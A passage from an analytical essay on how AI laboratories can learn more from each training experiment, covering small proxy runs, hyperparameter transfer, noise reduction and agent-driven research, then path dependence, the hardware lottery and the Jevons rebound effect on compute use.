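Alternatively, the laboratory could put the savings into a more capable model. To raise a_K as fast as its algorithms improved, it would have to learn from smaller and smaller runs. If its algorithms improved tenfold a year and it could already learn as much from a run at a thousandth of full size as from a full-size run, it would have to learn as much from a run at a ten-thousandth of full size within a year.

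## How to learn more from each machine learning experiment

Researchers already choose much of the data and many of the settings for a large model through proxy experiments, in which they train small models to predict the results of training large ones. They can also save compute by stopping poor runs early, choosing each run more carefully, measuring results with less noise, or finding the answer in existing models. These methods differ in how much labor they take, and all of them sometimes give the wrong answer.

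### Smaller runs

One way to predict a large run is to train a series of small models, fit a curve to their results and extend it. The curve is a scaling law, and a common form is

L(C) = B/C^α + E

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and C is training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Researchers estimate E, B and α from the small runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured α at 0.093 for a small version of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. At that value, a thousand times as much compute removes almost half of the loss above E.

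The prediction is very sensitive to α. Suppose two designs do equally well in a small run, but α is 0.093 for one and 0.103 for the other. At a thousand times the compute, the design with the lower α will need about twice as much compute to reach the same loss, and at ten thousand times, 2.7 times as much. A laboratory that wants to extrapolate that far therefore has to measure α to within about 0.01, which takes several well-tuned runs of different sizes for each design.

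A simpler method is to train one small model per option and pick the best. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for choosing training data. The team, led from the Allen Institute for AI, trained 1,050 models, covering every combination of 25 data sets, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. The sizes ranged from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the seeds determined the starting parameters and the order of the data. Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80 percent of pairs of data sets in the same order as the largest models did, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

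In this study, the amount of data grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of model size. A 150-million-parameter run took roughly 2 percent of the compute of a full-size run, so a laboratory could test all 25 data sets at the smaller size with a little over half the compute of one full-size run. Most of the wrong choices are probably between data sets that are almost equally good, so they should do less harm than an error rate of 20 percent suggests.

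Eight ways of fitting scaling laws did no better, for the same compute, than simply ranking data sets by their results at one small model size. In principle, a scaling law can show that one data set will overtake another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues saw such crossovers often but found them hard to tell apart from noise.

Ranking data sets in this way takes little labor. Testing how reliable the rankings are took about 820,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $1.6 million at $2 an hour, or 60 percent of the cost of training the main Olmo 3 model. More researchers would not have reduced this cost much, because the team had to train the large models to learn which small models had given correct rankings.

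### Copying settings from a small model

Researchers also use small models to choose hyperparameters, the settings they fix before training. One of the most important is the learning rate, which determines how much the parameters change at each step. The best learning rate for a small model is often wrong for a large one. In an experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), widening a simple network from 256 to 8,192 units changed the best learning rate by roughly a factor of ten.

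To see why, take a network with one input, one output and n units in between. Each unit has an input weight and an output weight, and the network's output is the sum of their products. The weights start out random, so positive and negative products mostly cancel. The first training step changes each output weight in proportion to the unit's input weight, which adds the squares of the input weights to the sum. Squares don't cancel, so their total grows in proportion to n. At the same learning rate, the first step therefore moves the output of a network with 8,192 units about 32 times as far as that of one with 256.

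μTransfer (mu-transfer) rescales each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to its width, so that a training step has about the same effect in a network of any width. Researchers can then tune a small version of a model and copy the settings to the large one without further tuning. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with settings from a 40-million-parameter model outperformed the published results for the GPT-3 model of the same size. Tuning used 7 percent as much compute as training the large model.

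The theory behind μTransfer covers only changes in model width. Its inventors found in tests that settings also carried over to deeper models, other batch sizes and longer training, but they warned that settings meant to prevent overfitting do not transfer. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) shows that the best settings for a short run need adjustment before a longer one. A survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), describes experiments by Lingle that confirmed the method but showed that it is sensitive to details of the model's design. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) extends the method to models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Settings from a model with 38 million active parameters kept training stable over longer runs, with losses comparable to those of ordinary models.

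Applying μTransfer takes little labor because its inventors released a software package, but inventing it took much more. The μTransfer paper is the fifth in a series on the theory of wide networks, and new kinds of layers have needed their own derivations and tests. μTransfer is therefore a new method on the technology frontier rather than a way to put more hours into an old one. Abundant AI labor could help most with the derivations, which take a lot of thought and which researchers can check on small models first.

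### Shorter runs and fewer of them

Suppose a laboratory wants to compare 64 settings and needs 64 GPU-hours to train a model with each. Training them all in full would take 4,096 GPU-hours. Successive halving trains all 64 for one GPU-hour each and drops the worse half. It trains the remaining 32 for another GPU-hour each, drops the worse half again, trains the remaining 16 for two more, and continues until one setting has had its full 64 GPU-hours. The first round takes 64 GPU-hours and each of the six later rounds takes 32, for a total of 256, which is one sixteenth of the compute needed to train every setting in full.

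After the first hour, successive halving may drop a setting that learns slowly but would have ended up best. Hyperband, an algorithm built on successive halving, reduces this risk by running several versions of the procedure, each with about the same budget. One version starts 64 settings with an hour each. Others start fewer settings but train them longer before the first cut, and the last trains four settings for the full 64 hours. Running seven versions would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, still less than half of the full comparison, and researchers wouldn't need to know in advance how long to wait before the first cut.

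There is some evidence that early results are good enough for choosing data. Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking data sets by the results of partly trained models was as accurate as ranking them by the results of smaller models fully trained with the same compute. A laboratory can therefore either shorten its runs or shrink its models and expect about the same reliability from the same compute.

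Bayesian optimization avoids some runs by using earlier results to choose the next one. A statistical model predicts the score of each untried setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A common rule is to run the setting with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would beat the best score so far, counting any lower score as zero improvement.

For example, the model might predict that a cautious change will beat the best score by 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that a bold change will fall 0.1 points short, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The expected improvement is 0.05 points for the cautious change and 0.11 for the bold one, so the procedure tries the bold one. After the run, it updates its predictions and chooses again.

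Once the software exists, these procedures need little labor beyond choosing which settings to vary and over what range, and checking that the score measures the right thing. Both kinds of procedure make no use of most of what a researcher knows. A person who looks at a poor run may see that a bug caused it, or that this type of model always starts slowly. People rarely have time to study every run that closely, but a large staff of AI systems working as researchers might, though this would use some inference compute.

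### Measuring small gains

Two runs with the same settings give different results if their random seeds differ. At the largest model size in *DataDecide*, the standard deviation across such runs was as high as 2 points of accuracy for some data sets. Many useful improvements are smaller than that.

Suppose a new method raises a benchmark score by 0.3 points, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.5. If a laboratory trains one model with each method, the better method will win only 66 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of runs it needs with each method is

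n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5²/0.3² ≈ 44

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 percent level and the 80 percent chance. The comparison takes 88 runs in total. If the gain were only 0.1 points, it would take nine times as many.

Much of this noise cancels out if the laboratory runs the two methods in pairs, with the same starting parameters and data order, and measures the difference within each pair. If the paired results have correlation r, the number of pairs needed is (1 − r) times the number above.

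| Correlation between paired runs | Pairs needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.8, pairing saves about 80 percent of the compute. The formula assumes that the laboratory already knows how much the results vary. If the laboratory has to estimate that variation from the same runs, it needs about 11 pairs instead of nine.

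Pairing takes some engineering because the code has to reproduce the same starting parameters and data order in both runs. It also works only if the paired runs stay similar. A new architecture may not have the same parameters as the old one, and small differences can grow during a long run, so researchers have to measure the correlation between paired results before they rely on it.

A better benchmark can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025), another study from the Allen Institute for AI, measured two properties of a benchmark. Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by their average score. Noise is how much one model's score varies over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training), again relative to the average. The ratio of signal to noise explained 63 percent of the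 variation between benchmarks in how often small models ranked data sets correctly, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well.

Measuring a benchmark's noise takes almost no extra compute. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models with different starting parameters or data orders and found that benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between these models also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run. A laboratory can therefore find out which benchmarks are noisy without repeating any runs.

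They then tried several ways to improve the ratio. The most effective was to replace the count of correct answers with bits per byte, which measures how little probability a model gives to the correct answer. For models with 150 million parameters, this raised the share of correct rankings from 77 to 84 percent on the average of 30 benchmarks, and from 68 to 95 percent on MBPP, a set of programming problems. Models that small solve hardly any of the MBPP problems, so counting solutions barely distinguishes them, but they still differ in how much probability they give to the correct solution.

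Dropping poor questions helped too. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 16 selected subjects ranked models correctly 2.6 percentage points more often than the whole test did. Averaging each model's score over several checkpoints improved rankings by a similar amount across all 30 benchmarks.

A less noisy measure can still fail to predict the result a laboratory cares about. Magnusson and colleagues also used probabilities to score small models, but on two mathematics benchmarks this did not help them predict which large models would solve more problems. It helped only when they scored the large models by probabilities too, which is of little use to a laboratory that wants models to solve problems.

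All these improvements took analysis and rescoring but few new training runs. They also help every later experiment that uses the same benchmark, which makes benchmark design a good use of cheap labor.

### Learning from models that already exist

Heineman and colleagues trained 20 models and took more than 400 others from earlier projects, including *DataDecide*. Testing an existing model takes some inference compute but no training. The 820,000 GPU-hours behind *DataDecide* have already supported a second study. Because the models are public, others can also use them to test their own prediction methods.

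Laboratories have a similar resource in their own records, such as the thousands of runs in Kyutai's logs. Before starting a new run, a team could check whether an old one already contains the answer. People seldom have time for this, but a large supply of AI labor could make it routine.

Comparisons of existing models are hard to interpret because the models usually differ in many ways at once. Ho and others compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that pre-training algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill later argued that this estimate may be about ten times too high, because models trained with more compute also tend to look more efficient. Statistical work can expose such a problem without using GPUs, but resolving it may require controlled experiments.

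### When small runs give the wrong answer

Small runs can mislead because of how researchers set them up. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 23 data sets with a 125-million-parameter model, and again with a 1-billion-parameter model tuned separately for each data set. When the small model used a standard learning rate, the two rankings disagreed badly. In one comparison, raising the learning rate slightly reversed the order of a data set and a more thoroughly deduplicated version of it.

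The reason lies in how the learning rate, η (eta), enters the result of a training step. The change in loss on new text after one step is approximately

−η × alignment + (η²/2) × curvature

Alignment measures how well the step that suits the training data also suits the new text. Curvature measures how much the step overshoots. At a normal learning rate, both matter, and a data set with better alignment can do worse because of its curvature. If the learning rate η is tiny, the curvature term, which depends on η², almost disappears and only alignment matters.

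Wang and colleagues therefore trained their small models with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual. These models learned much less, but they ranked the data sets far better, and their rankings had a rank correlation above 0.95 with those of the large models. The method needs no extra runs and hardly any labor. But the proof covers only a simplified type of network, and the study doesn't show whether the result holds for models much larger than 1 billion parameters. The result also casts some doubt on the 80 percent figure in *DataDecide*, because Magnusson and colleagues did not tune their large models separately for each data set.

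Changing the learning rate will not help if an improvement has little effect until models are large. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with the LSTM, the older design they replaced, in models of up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed about one eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the largest compute budgets of 2023, the team estimated that an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

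One estimate is that pre-training algorithms became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023 at 2023 compute budgets, a factor of 2.1 a year. Two changes that help more at larger scale account for 88 percent of this gain, measured in logarithms. At small scale, the total gain over those years was less than a hundredfold, even allowing for better data.

The Transformer was already well ahead at the smallest scale the team tested, so a small run would still have picked it but underestimated its advantage. Small runs also seem reliable for most of the changes that researchers have made to the Transformer since 2017. Those changes give about the same proportional gain at every size tested, and most save less than half the compute.

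The other important change was a new rule for dividing extra compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Kaplan and others at OpenAI recommended, based on small runs, putting most of the extra compute into the model. Two years later, a team at Google DeepMind found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The two rules perform about equally well in the range that Kaplan tested, but by 2023 following the old one would have taken 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same performance. Later studies attributed the difference between the rules to the small size of Kaplan's models, a failure to count some of the parameters, and a warm-up period that was the same length for every model. More careful analysis could have caught the last two problems without larger runs.

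Testing one change at a time is another source of error. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from individual changes, they predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes combined produced only a 7.9-fold one. A laboratory that adopts many improvements therefore has to test them together, which takes more runs.

The figures for 2023 are uncertain because they too come from small models. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude in compute, and researchers have done much less work to find the best settings for large LSTMs than for Transformers. Progress may also depend less on scale than the historical record implies. The compute used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so researchers had good reason to look for improvements that worked well in larger models. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for gains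 at the scale those chips allowed.

At least one recent improvement developed on very small models has carried over to very large ones. Muon, a method for updating parameters during training, came out of a public competition to train a GPT-2-level model as fast as possible. It cut the record training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, later adopted it.

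### What automated agents have found on small budgets

AI agents have done well where they can test an idea quickly and cheaply. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) collects examples up to the spring of 2026. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of the Gemini training code by 23 percent and found a scheduling rule that freed 0.7 percent of Google's computing power. Anthropic gives its models a similar task, speeding up the training code for a small language model.

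The most detailed example of research on a small budget is autoresearch, a project by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. His agent tried to lower the loss of a small language model trained for about five minutes on a single GPU. In two days it tested about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together reduced the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by about 11 percent. Karpathy had already tuned the code himself without finding these changes.

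At $2 per GPU-hour, 700 five-minute runs would cost less than $120, or about 17 cents each. The agent's inference, which served as the research labor, could easily have cost more than the experiments. If it did, it would have made sense to spend more compute on each test.

More compute per test would also have made the results more reliable. If none of the 700 changes had any effect and the agent ran a two-sided test at the 5 percent level on each, about 18 would still look like improvements. One of the changes the agent kept was a different random seed. The 11 percent gain shows that the 20 changes were useful as a group, but some of them may have done nothing.

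The agents' discoveries have mostly been simple. In the competition that produced Muon, participants set 77 records in less than two years, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. Four recent records involved AI systems, and the two that Cunningham and Shetty describe each saved about 1 percent, by replacing slow loops with library functions and by combining two operations on the GPU. In several code optimization benchmarks, agents also found easy speedups but no new algorithms.

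Cunningham and Shetty compare this to picking apples with a robot that can reach only the lower branches. The share of possible improvements that nobody has found yet is

h × e^(−r_H × x_H − r_A × x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H × x_H)

Here h is the share of improvements within the agents' reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. Agents find improvements faster than people for the same money, but they can find only those within their reach, while people can find any improvement.

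Suppose agents can find half of the possible improvements (h = ½), and find these ten times as fast per dollar as people do. The best plan is to spend on agents until they have found 89 percent of what they can reach, and then switch to people. Up to that point, a dollar spent on agents achieves as much, on average, as $2.70 spent on people. If the laboratory then spent the same amount on agents again, a dollar would achieve only as much, on average, as 42 cents spent on people.

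By this reasoning, a million agents of the same ability are worth far less than a million researchers. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent in March 2026 could improve a well-studied piece of code by as much as a professional would in a week to a month, but that running it twice would not double the gain. A stronger agent could find improvements that a weaker one can't, so each new model would bring another burst of easy discoveries. The estimate is rough and describes agents that are now more than six months old.

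The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, but that compute affects which improvements are feasible. Cunningham and Shetty suggest that agents find it hard to improve pre-training because testing whether a change works at scale takes a lot of time and compute. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to help more with running finished models efficiently, where tests need little compute, than with designing new architectures. More reliable small runs would let agents test more ideas without help.

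So far, agents have mainly produced faster code and better settings, which are compute-saving algorithms. No agent in the examples invented a research method such as μTransfer or worked out why a slight change in the learning rate reverses the ranking of two data sets.

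## Why research could stay with compute-intensive methods

AI agents may have kept to faster code and better settings simply because these are the easiest things to test. They may also have done so because today's tools, habits and training data suit the methods researchers already use. A method that would be better with more work may then never get that work. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on earlier choices as well as on today's prices.

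### When use makes a method better

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled the choice between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. Suppose laboratories choose one after another between two research methods. The compute-heavy method is worth 10 to the first laboratory and gains 1 with each adoption, as people share code and learn the pitfalls. The compute-light method is worth only 5 at first but would gain 3 with each adoption. The first laboratory picks the compute-heavy method, and so does every later one, because the other method stays at 5. After 100 adoptions the compute-heavy method is worth 110, whereas the compute-light method would have been worth 305 if the laboratories had adopted it instead.

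Chance also matters in Arthur's own example. Half of the adopters prefer each of two technologies, and they arrive in random order. If a lead of ten adopters outweighs anybody's preference, one technology will reach that lead after 100 choices on average, and everyone will choose it from then on. Nobody could have predicted which one, and a small subsidy for the other would no longer help.

The best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the layout to attempts in the 1860s and 1870s to stop the type bars from jamming. The United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on that layout. David's three reasons are that a typist's training is useful only on a matching machine, the whole system gets cheaper as more people use it, and retraining is expensive.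 Manufacturers could change the keys cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

Economists disagree about whether QWERTY's dominance did any harm. David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is the worse design, and ergonomic studies put Dvorak's advantage at only about 2 to 6 percent. The case is therefore better evidence of how a standard becomes dominant than of a market getting stuck with an inferior one.

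David's three conditions fit AI research fairly well. Training code, chips and researchers' skills have to work together, shared software gets better as more people use it, and chips are expensive to replace.

### Research that builds on its own past

Path dependence can also come from research itself, when past inventions make further inventions of the same kind easier. Acemoglu calls this state dependence. In his 2002 model, inventors choose between tools for labor and tools for compute, and the parameter δ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the strength of state dependence. When δ is 0, past inventions help both kinds of research equally, and when δ is 1, they help only research of their own kind. In between, the relative ease of inventing labor tools is proportional to (N_L/N_K)^δ, where N_L and N_K are the numbers of existing tools for labor and compute.

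Multiplying this by the relative value of a new tool gives the relative reward for working on labor tools, which Hémous and Olsen derive in a slightly different form:

Reward ∝ (L/K)^((σ − 1)/σ) × (N_L/N_K)^((δσ − 1)/σ)

The balance between the two kinds of tools is stable only if the second exponent is negative, so δσ must be below one. Otherwise, every new labor tool makes the next one more rewarding relative to compute tools, and researchers end up working on only one kind.

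When the balance is stable, inventors adjust until the two rewards are equal, and the long-run elasticity becomes

σ_long = (1 − δσ)/(2 − δ − σ)

At δ = 0, this is the earlier formula, 1/(2 − σ). The table shows what happens at higher values of δ if the short-run σ is 0.7.

| State dependence, δ | Long-run σ | Rise in compute's relative productivity with 100× labor | Rise in L/K if labor becomes 100 times cheaper |
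|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 4-fold | 35-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.81 | 8-fold | 42-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 42-fold | 71-fold |
| 1 | 1 | 100-fold | 100-fold |

When labor and compute are complements, state dependence doesn't keep research on its old methods. σ is then below one and δ is at most one, so δσ is below one and the balance is stable. Cheap labor first makes compute tools more rewarding to invent, and each new tool then makes the next one easier to invent. The shift therefore goes further than it would without state dependence, but it also takes longer. If compute tools doubled in productivity every year while labor tools stood still, a fourfold shift would take two years and a hundredfold shift almost seven.

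If labor and compute are substitutes, research can stay with compute-intensive methods. With σ = 1.5 and δ = 0.8, δσ is 1.2, and a tenfold lead in compute tools makes further work on them 36 percent more rewarding than work on labor tools, other things equal. But increasing labor enlarges the market for labor tools, and a 2.5-fold increase would be enough to cancel the advantage here.

### Competing research programs

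A laboratory chooses between whole research programs, as well as between improving labor and improving compute. One program might try many variants in large runs, while another might rely on theory and small proxy experiments. Each program needs both labor and compute, and these can be complements within it. But the programs can be substitutes for each other, because a laboratory that learns from theory which design to use may not need the large runs. In that case, research can get stuck with the compute-heavy program even though labor and compute are complements.

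In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues studied this kind of competition between clean and dirty technology, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. In their model, scientists choose which of the two to work on, and their inventions build on earlier ones of the same kind. Workers can also move between the two. As Hémous and Olsen explain, scientists go where revenue is highest, adjusted for how easy it is to invent there. If the two technologies are substitutes, the more advanced one attracts more workers and earns more revenue, so scientists choose to work on it.

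Let A_light and A_heavy be the productivity of the two research programs. If a month's work improves either program by the same percentage, the relative reward for working on the compute-light program is roughly

(A_light/A_heavy)^(σ_p − 1), where σ_p = 1 + β(ε − 1)

Here ε is the elasticity of substitution between the findings of the two programs, and β is labor's share of income within each program. With ε = 3 and β = ½, σ_p is 2, so the relative reward equals the ratio of the two productivities.

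Suppose the compute-heavy program starts out twice as productive as the compute-light one. Work on the compute-light program is half as rewarding, so everyone works on the compute-heavy program, which improves by 10 percent a month. After ten months it is 5.2 times as productive as the compute-light program, and the incentive to switch is weaker than it was at the start.

A temporary push can end this. If the laboratory moved all its researchers to the compute-light program at the start, that program would catch up in a little over seven months, and researchers would then stay with it by choice. If the laboratory waited ten months, the push would have to last more than 17 months. During the push, the laboratory would be improving its weaker program while the stronger one did not improve. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly found that delay makes a switch to clean technology more costly by lengthening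 the period of slow growth.

"The Environment and Directed Technical Change" recommends a carbon tax to reduce current emissions and research subsidies to redirect innovation. If clean and dirty inputs are close enough substitutes, both policies can be temporary. If they are weaker substitutes, intervention has to be permanent, because growth in the clean sector doesn't reduce the use of dirty inputs enough by itself. If they are complements, preventing environmental disaster requires ending long-run growth.

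A laboratory with no emissions to prevent needs less outside incentive to adopt compute-saving methods. Patents in the model last for one period, so scientists ignore how their inventions help later ones. A laboratory that keeps its methods secret for years would gain from those later inventions, which could justify the investment. It might still hesitate if competitors were likely to copy the new methods or if its managers judged research teams on quarterly results.

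Scarcity can also redirect research without government help. Acemoglu and colleagues found that this can happen when the dirty technology uses a resource that is running out, because the resource's price rises. Scarce compute could have the same effect. If findings from the compute-heavy program become x times as expensive relative to the others, the relative reward for compute-light work rises by a factor of x^(ε − 1), or x² in this example. An x of 2.3 would be enough to cancel even the 5.2-fold lead. In the earlier example of a laboratory choosing between its usual method and a more careful one, a fall in the wage from $10 to $1 made the usual method 3.1 times as expensive relative to the careful one. With these made-up numbers, that fall in the wage would end the lock-in.

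Lock-in is also less likely when progress in one program helps the other. Large runs show which small runs to trust, as they did in *DataDecide*, so the compute-light program benefits from compute-intensive work. Hémous and Olsen show that with such spillovers, and with labor able to move between programs, path dependence requires σ_p above 2 − δ. If half-strength state dependence (δ = 0.5) applied to research programs, σ_p would have to be above 1.5.

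If every promising small run needs a large run to confirm it, small-run and large-run methods are complements. Improving the weaker method then brings a larger gain, and research doesn't get locked into compute-intensive methods. The risk of lock-in is therefore greatest where small runs could replace large ones, which is also where switching would save the most compute.

There is some evidence of path dependence in the field the model was built for. *Green innovation and the transition toward a clean economy* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2023) reports that firms' past research affects whether they now work on green or dirty technology.

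### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that the available chips and software often determine which ideas in computer science succeed. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits those tools, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time handled one instruction after another and were slow at multiplying matrices, which neural networks do constantly. GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics, were much better at multiplying matrices. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

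Until the mid-1980s, most AI research was on symbolic systems, for which people wrote out knowledge as logical rules. This approach needed a lot of labor and suited the computers and programming languages of the day. Hooker describes this history as one of delay, but it also fits Hicks's theory. Researchers favored methods that relied on human knowledge when compute was scarce, and moved to more compute-intensive methods when GPUs made compute plentiful.

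Chip designers have built today's chips around matrix multiplication, which favors neural networks. Capsule networks, designed to recognize objects more reliably from different angles, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs. Hooker uses them to show that specialized chips make unusual ideas more expensive to test, whether or not those ideas are good. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion models, which might turn out better than Transformers in the long run but, unlike Transformers, lack efficient hardware.

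Hooker puts the cost of a next-generation chip at $30 million to $80 million and its development time at two to three years. A chip pays off only if people still need it more than three years later, so chip companies are cautious and design for models that already have many users.

Reliance on existing chips is mostly an obstacle to new algorithms. Many compute-saving research methods, such as stopping poor runs early or comparing runs in pairs, work on existing GPUs. A laboratory could adopt them without waiting for new chips, as long as it kept studying models that its current chips run well.

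### The lesson researchers drew from scale

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known argument for relying on compute in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, fields where researchers tried to build in what people know about the problem, but general methods that could use more compute eventually did better. He concluded that researchers should work on methods that keep improving as compute grows, mainly search and learning.

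Sutton's argument assumes that compute keeps getting cheaper. Researchers who spend years adding human knowledge to a system lose out because a general method can use far more compute by the time they finish. That advantage doesn't appear over a few months on a fixed stock of chips. His essay is also about how AI systems work, whereas a compute-saving research method changes how researchers choose between systems. A laboratory can use theory and small runs to find the general method that scales best, and this would be consistent with his advice.

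The lesson may still influence research where its reasoning doesn't apply. Managers who have repeatedly seen larger runs succeed may give compute to the next large run before considering other uses for it. They would often be right, but would learn little about the alternatives.

In 2020, Hooker doubted that scaling would keep producing worthwhile gains. She cited an image-recognition model that had almost twice as many parameters as its predecessor (41.1 million instead of 21.8 million) but was only slightly more accurate (80 percent instead of 78.8). She has since argued more fully that the returns to scale are weakening. Her 2020 example was a poor guide to language models, which became much more capable as they grew after that year.

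In the scaling law that Gundlach and colleagues measured, with α at 0.093, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 19 percent of the remaining avoidable loss. The absolute gain shrinks each time even though the law hasn't changed, so small gains from extra compute don't by themselves show that returns are weakening. Returns would be weakening in a stronger sense if α fell, or if lower loss no longer made models more useful.

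If Hooker is right about the larger trend, the compute-heavy program will improve more slowly and researchers will have less reason to stay with it. In the earlier example, where the compute-heavy program starts out twice as productive, a month's work would be equally rewarding on either program if it improved the compute-light one by twice as large a percentage.

Automated researchers might also inherit a habit of relying on compute-intensive methods, because language models learn to do research partly from papers and code that people wrote while compute was growing rapidly. An AI researcher asked to improve a model may therefore suggest another hyperparameter sweep when careful reasoning would be enough. The simple discoveries that agents have made so far are consistent with this conjecture, but they are equally consistent with agents being unable to invent better methods. Training could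 also correct this habit, for example by rewarding AI researchers for what they learn per GPU-hour.

### Whether cheap labor can rebuild the tools

The main counterargument is that path dependence comes largely from the cost of switching, and much of that cost is labor. Somebody has to rewrite the training code, build new tests and find good settings for a method nobody has used before.

Suppose switching to a compute-light program costs $50 million in labor, plus $30 million in compute to confirm that its results can be trusted, and saves $40 million a year. The switch pays for itself in two years. If labor becomes ten times cheaper, that time falls to ten and a half months. Even if labor were free, it would still take nine months to recover the cost of the compute.

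Cheap labor would also make neglected approaches easier to judge. A comparison between Transformers and large LSTMs, for example, partly reflects how much tuning each has had. AI researchers could write efficient code for the less popular design and work out how its settings should change as the model grows, though they would still need GPUs to test the results.

There is good evidence that agents can do some of this work. AlphaEvolve's speedup of the Gemini training code shows that an agent can improve the low-level software that a design's speed depends on. Hooker also expects many easy gains of this kind, because programmers neglected efficiency while computers kept getting faster. But Gemini's code was already in heavy use, and the other successes Cunningham and Shetty collected were mostly improvements to working systems. These successes are weak evidence that agents could make a neglected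 approach competitive, because the agents would have to build most of its tools and recognize its promise while it still performed badly.

Researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write software and algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build them. With cheap labor, a laboratory could afford to do this for many designs at once. But manufacturing would remain slow and expensive. Hooker cites an estimate of $7 billion for building a chip factory in 2017, and lead times of 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials.

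In David's account, manufacturers adapted typewriters to typists' habits because changing the keys cost less than changing the habits. In AI research, cheap labor would make code and working habits easier to change, while chips would stay expensive. Researchers would then adapt their methods to the chips their laboratories already own. A laboratory could quickly adopt compute-saving methods that run well on GPUs, but those that need different hardware could be neglected for years.

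## What happens to compute use when experiments become cheaper

A laboratory that adopts compute-saving methods may still use as many chip-hours in total as before, or more, because it has a reason to do more research when each finding takes less compute.

### Coal and the rebound effect

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons expected more efficient engines and furnaces to increase Britain's coal consumption. Many people at the time hoped they would make the country's coal last longer, which he called "wholly a confusion of ideas". His example was the blast furnace. If a furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, making iron becomes more profitable and attracts investment. The price of iron then falls, people buy more of it, and eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved.

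In Scotland, ironmakers had cut the coal they needed per ton of iron to less than a third of its earlier level, yet their total coal consumption had risen tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Efficiency was only one cause of that growth. According to a passage on the iron trade that Jevons quotes, better furnaces accounted for just "some part" of it.

Efficiency can also create new uses. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it. Jevons remarks that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engines did at least ten times as much work per bushel of coal as those of the 1760s, and they spread from draining mines to driving factories. Some experiments are not run for a similar reason. No laboratory tries to answer a question that would take a hundred full-size training runs, so no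 compute is used on it. A method that answers the question with one run could increase compute use.

Jevons made an exception for coal burned at home, about a third of the total. Families could save coal by going without a good fire, and most of it would be left for later generations. Going without doesn't encourage more consumption because it doesn't make coal cheaper to use. A manager who simply orders fewer runs will likewise save compute, but reducing the compute each run needs may not lower total use.

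The rebound effect is economists' current term for the part of an expected saving that is lost to extra use. With a rebound of 30 percent, a change that should save 100 chip-hours saves only 70. If the rebound is above 100 percent, total use rises, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox. John Maynard Keynes disputed Jevons's coal example in 1936, calling the argument "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

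### When total compute use rises

If a new method makes each chip-hour of experiments s times as productive, the same experimental work costs 1/s as much. Let η (eta) now stand for the demand elasticity for experiments, the percentage by which a laboratory increases its experimental work when that work becomes one percent cheaper. The laboratory then wants s^η times as much work, and each unit of work takes 1/s as many chip-hours. Compute use therefore changes by a factor of

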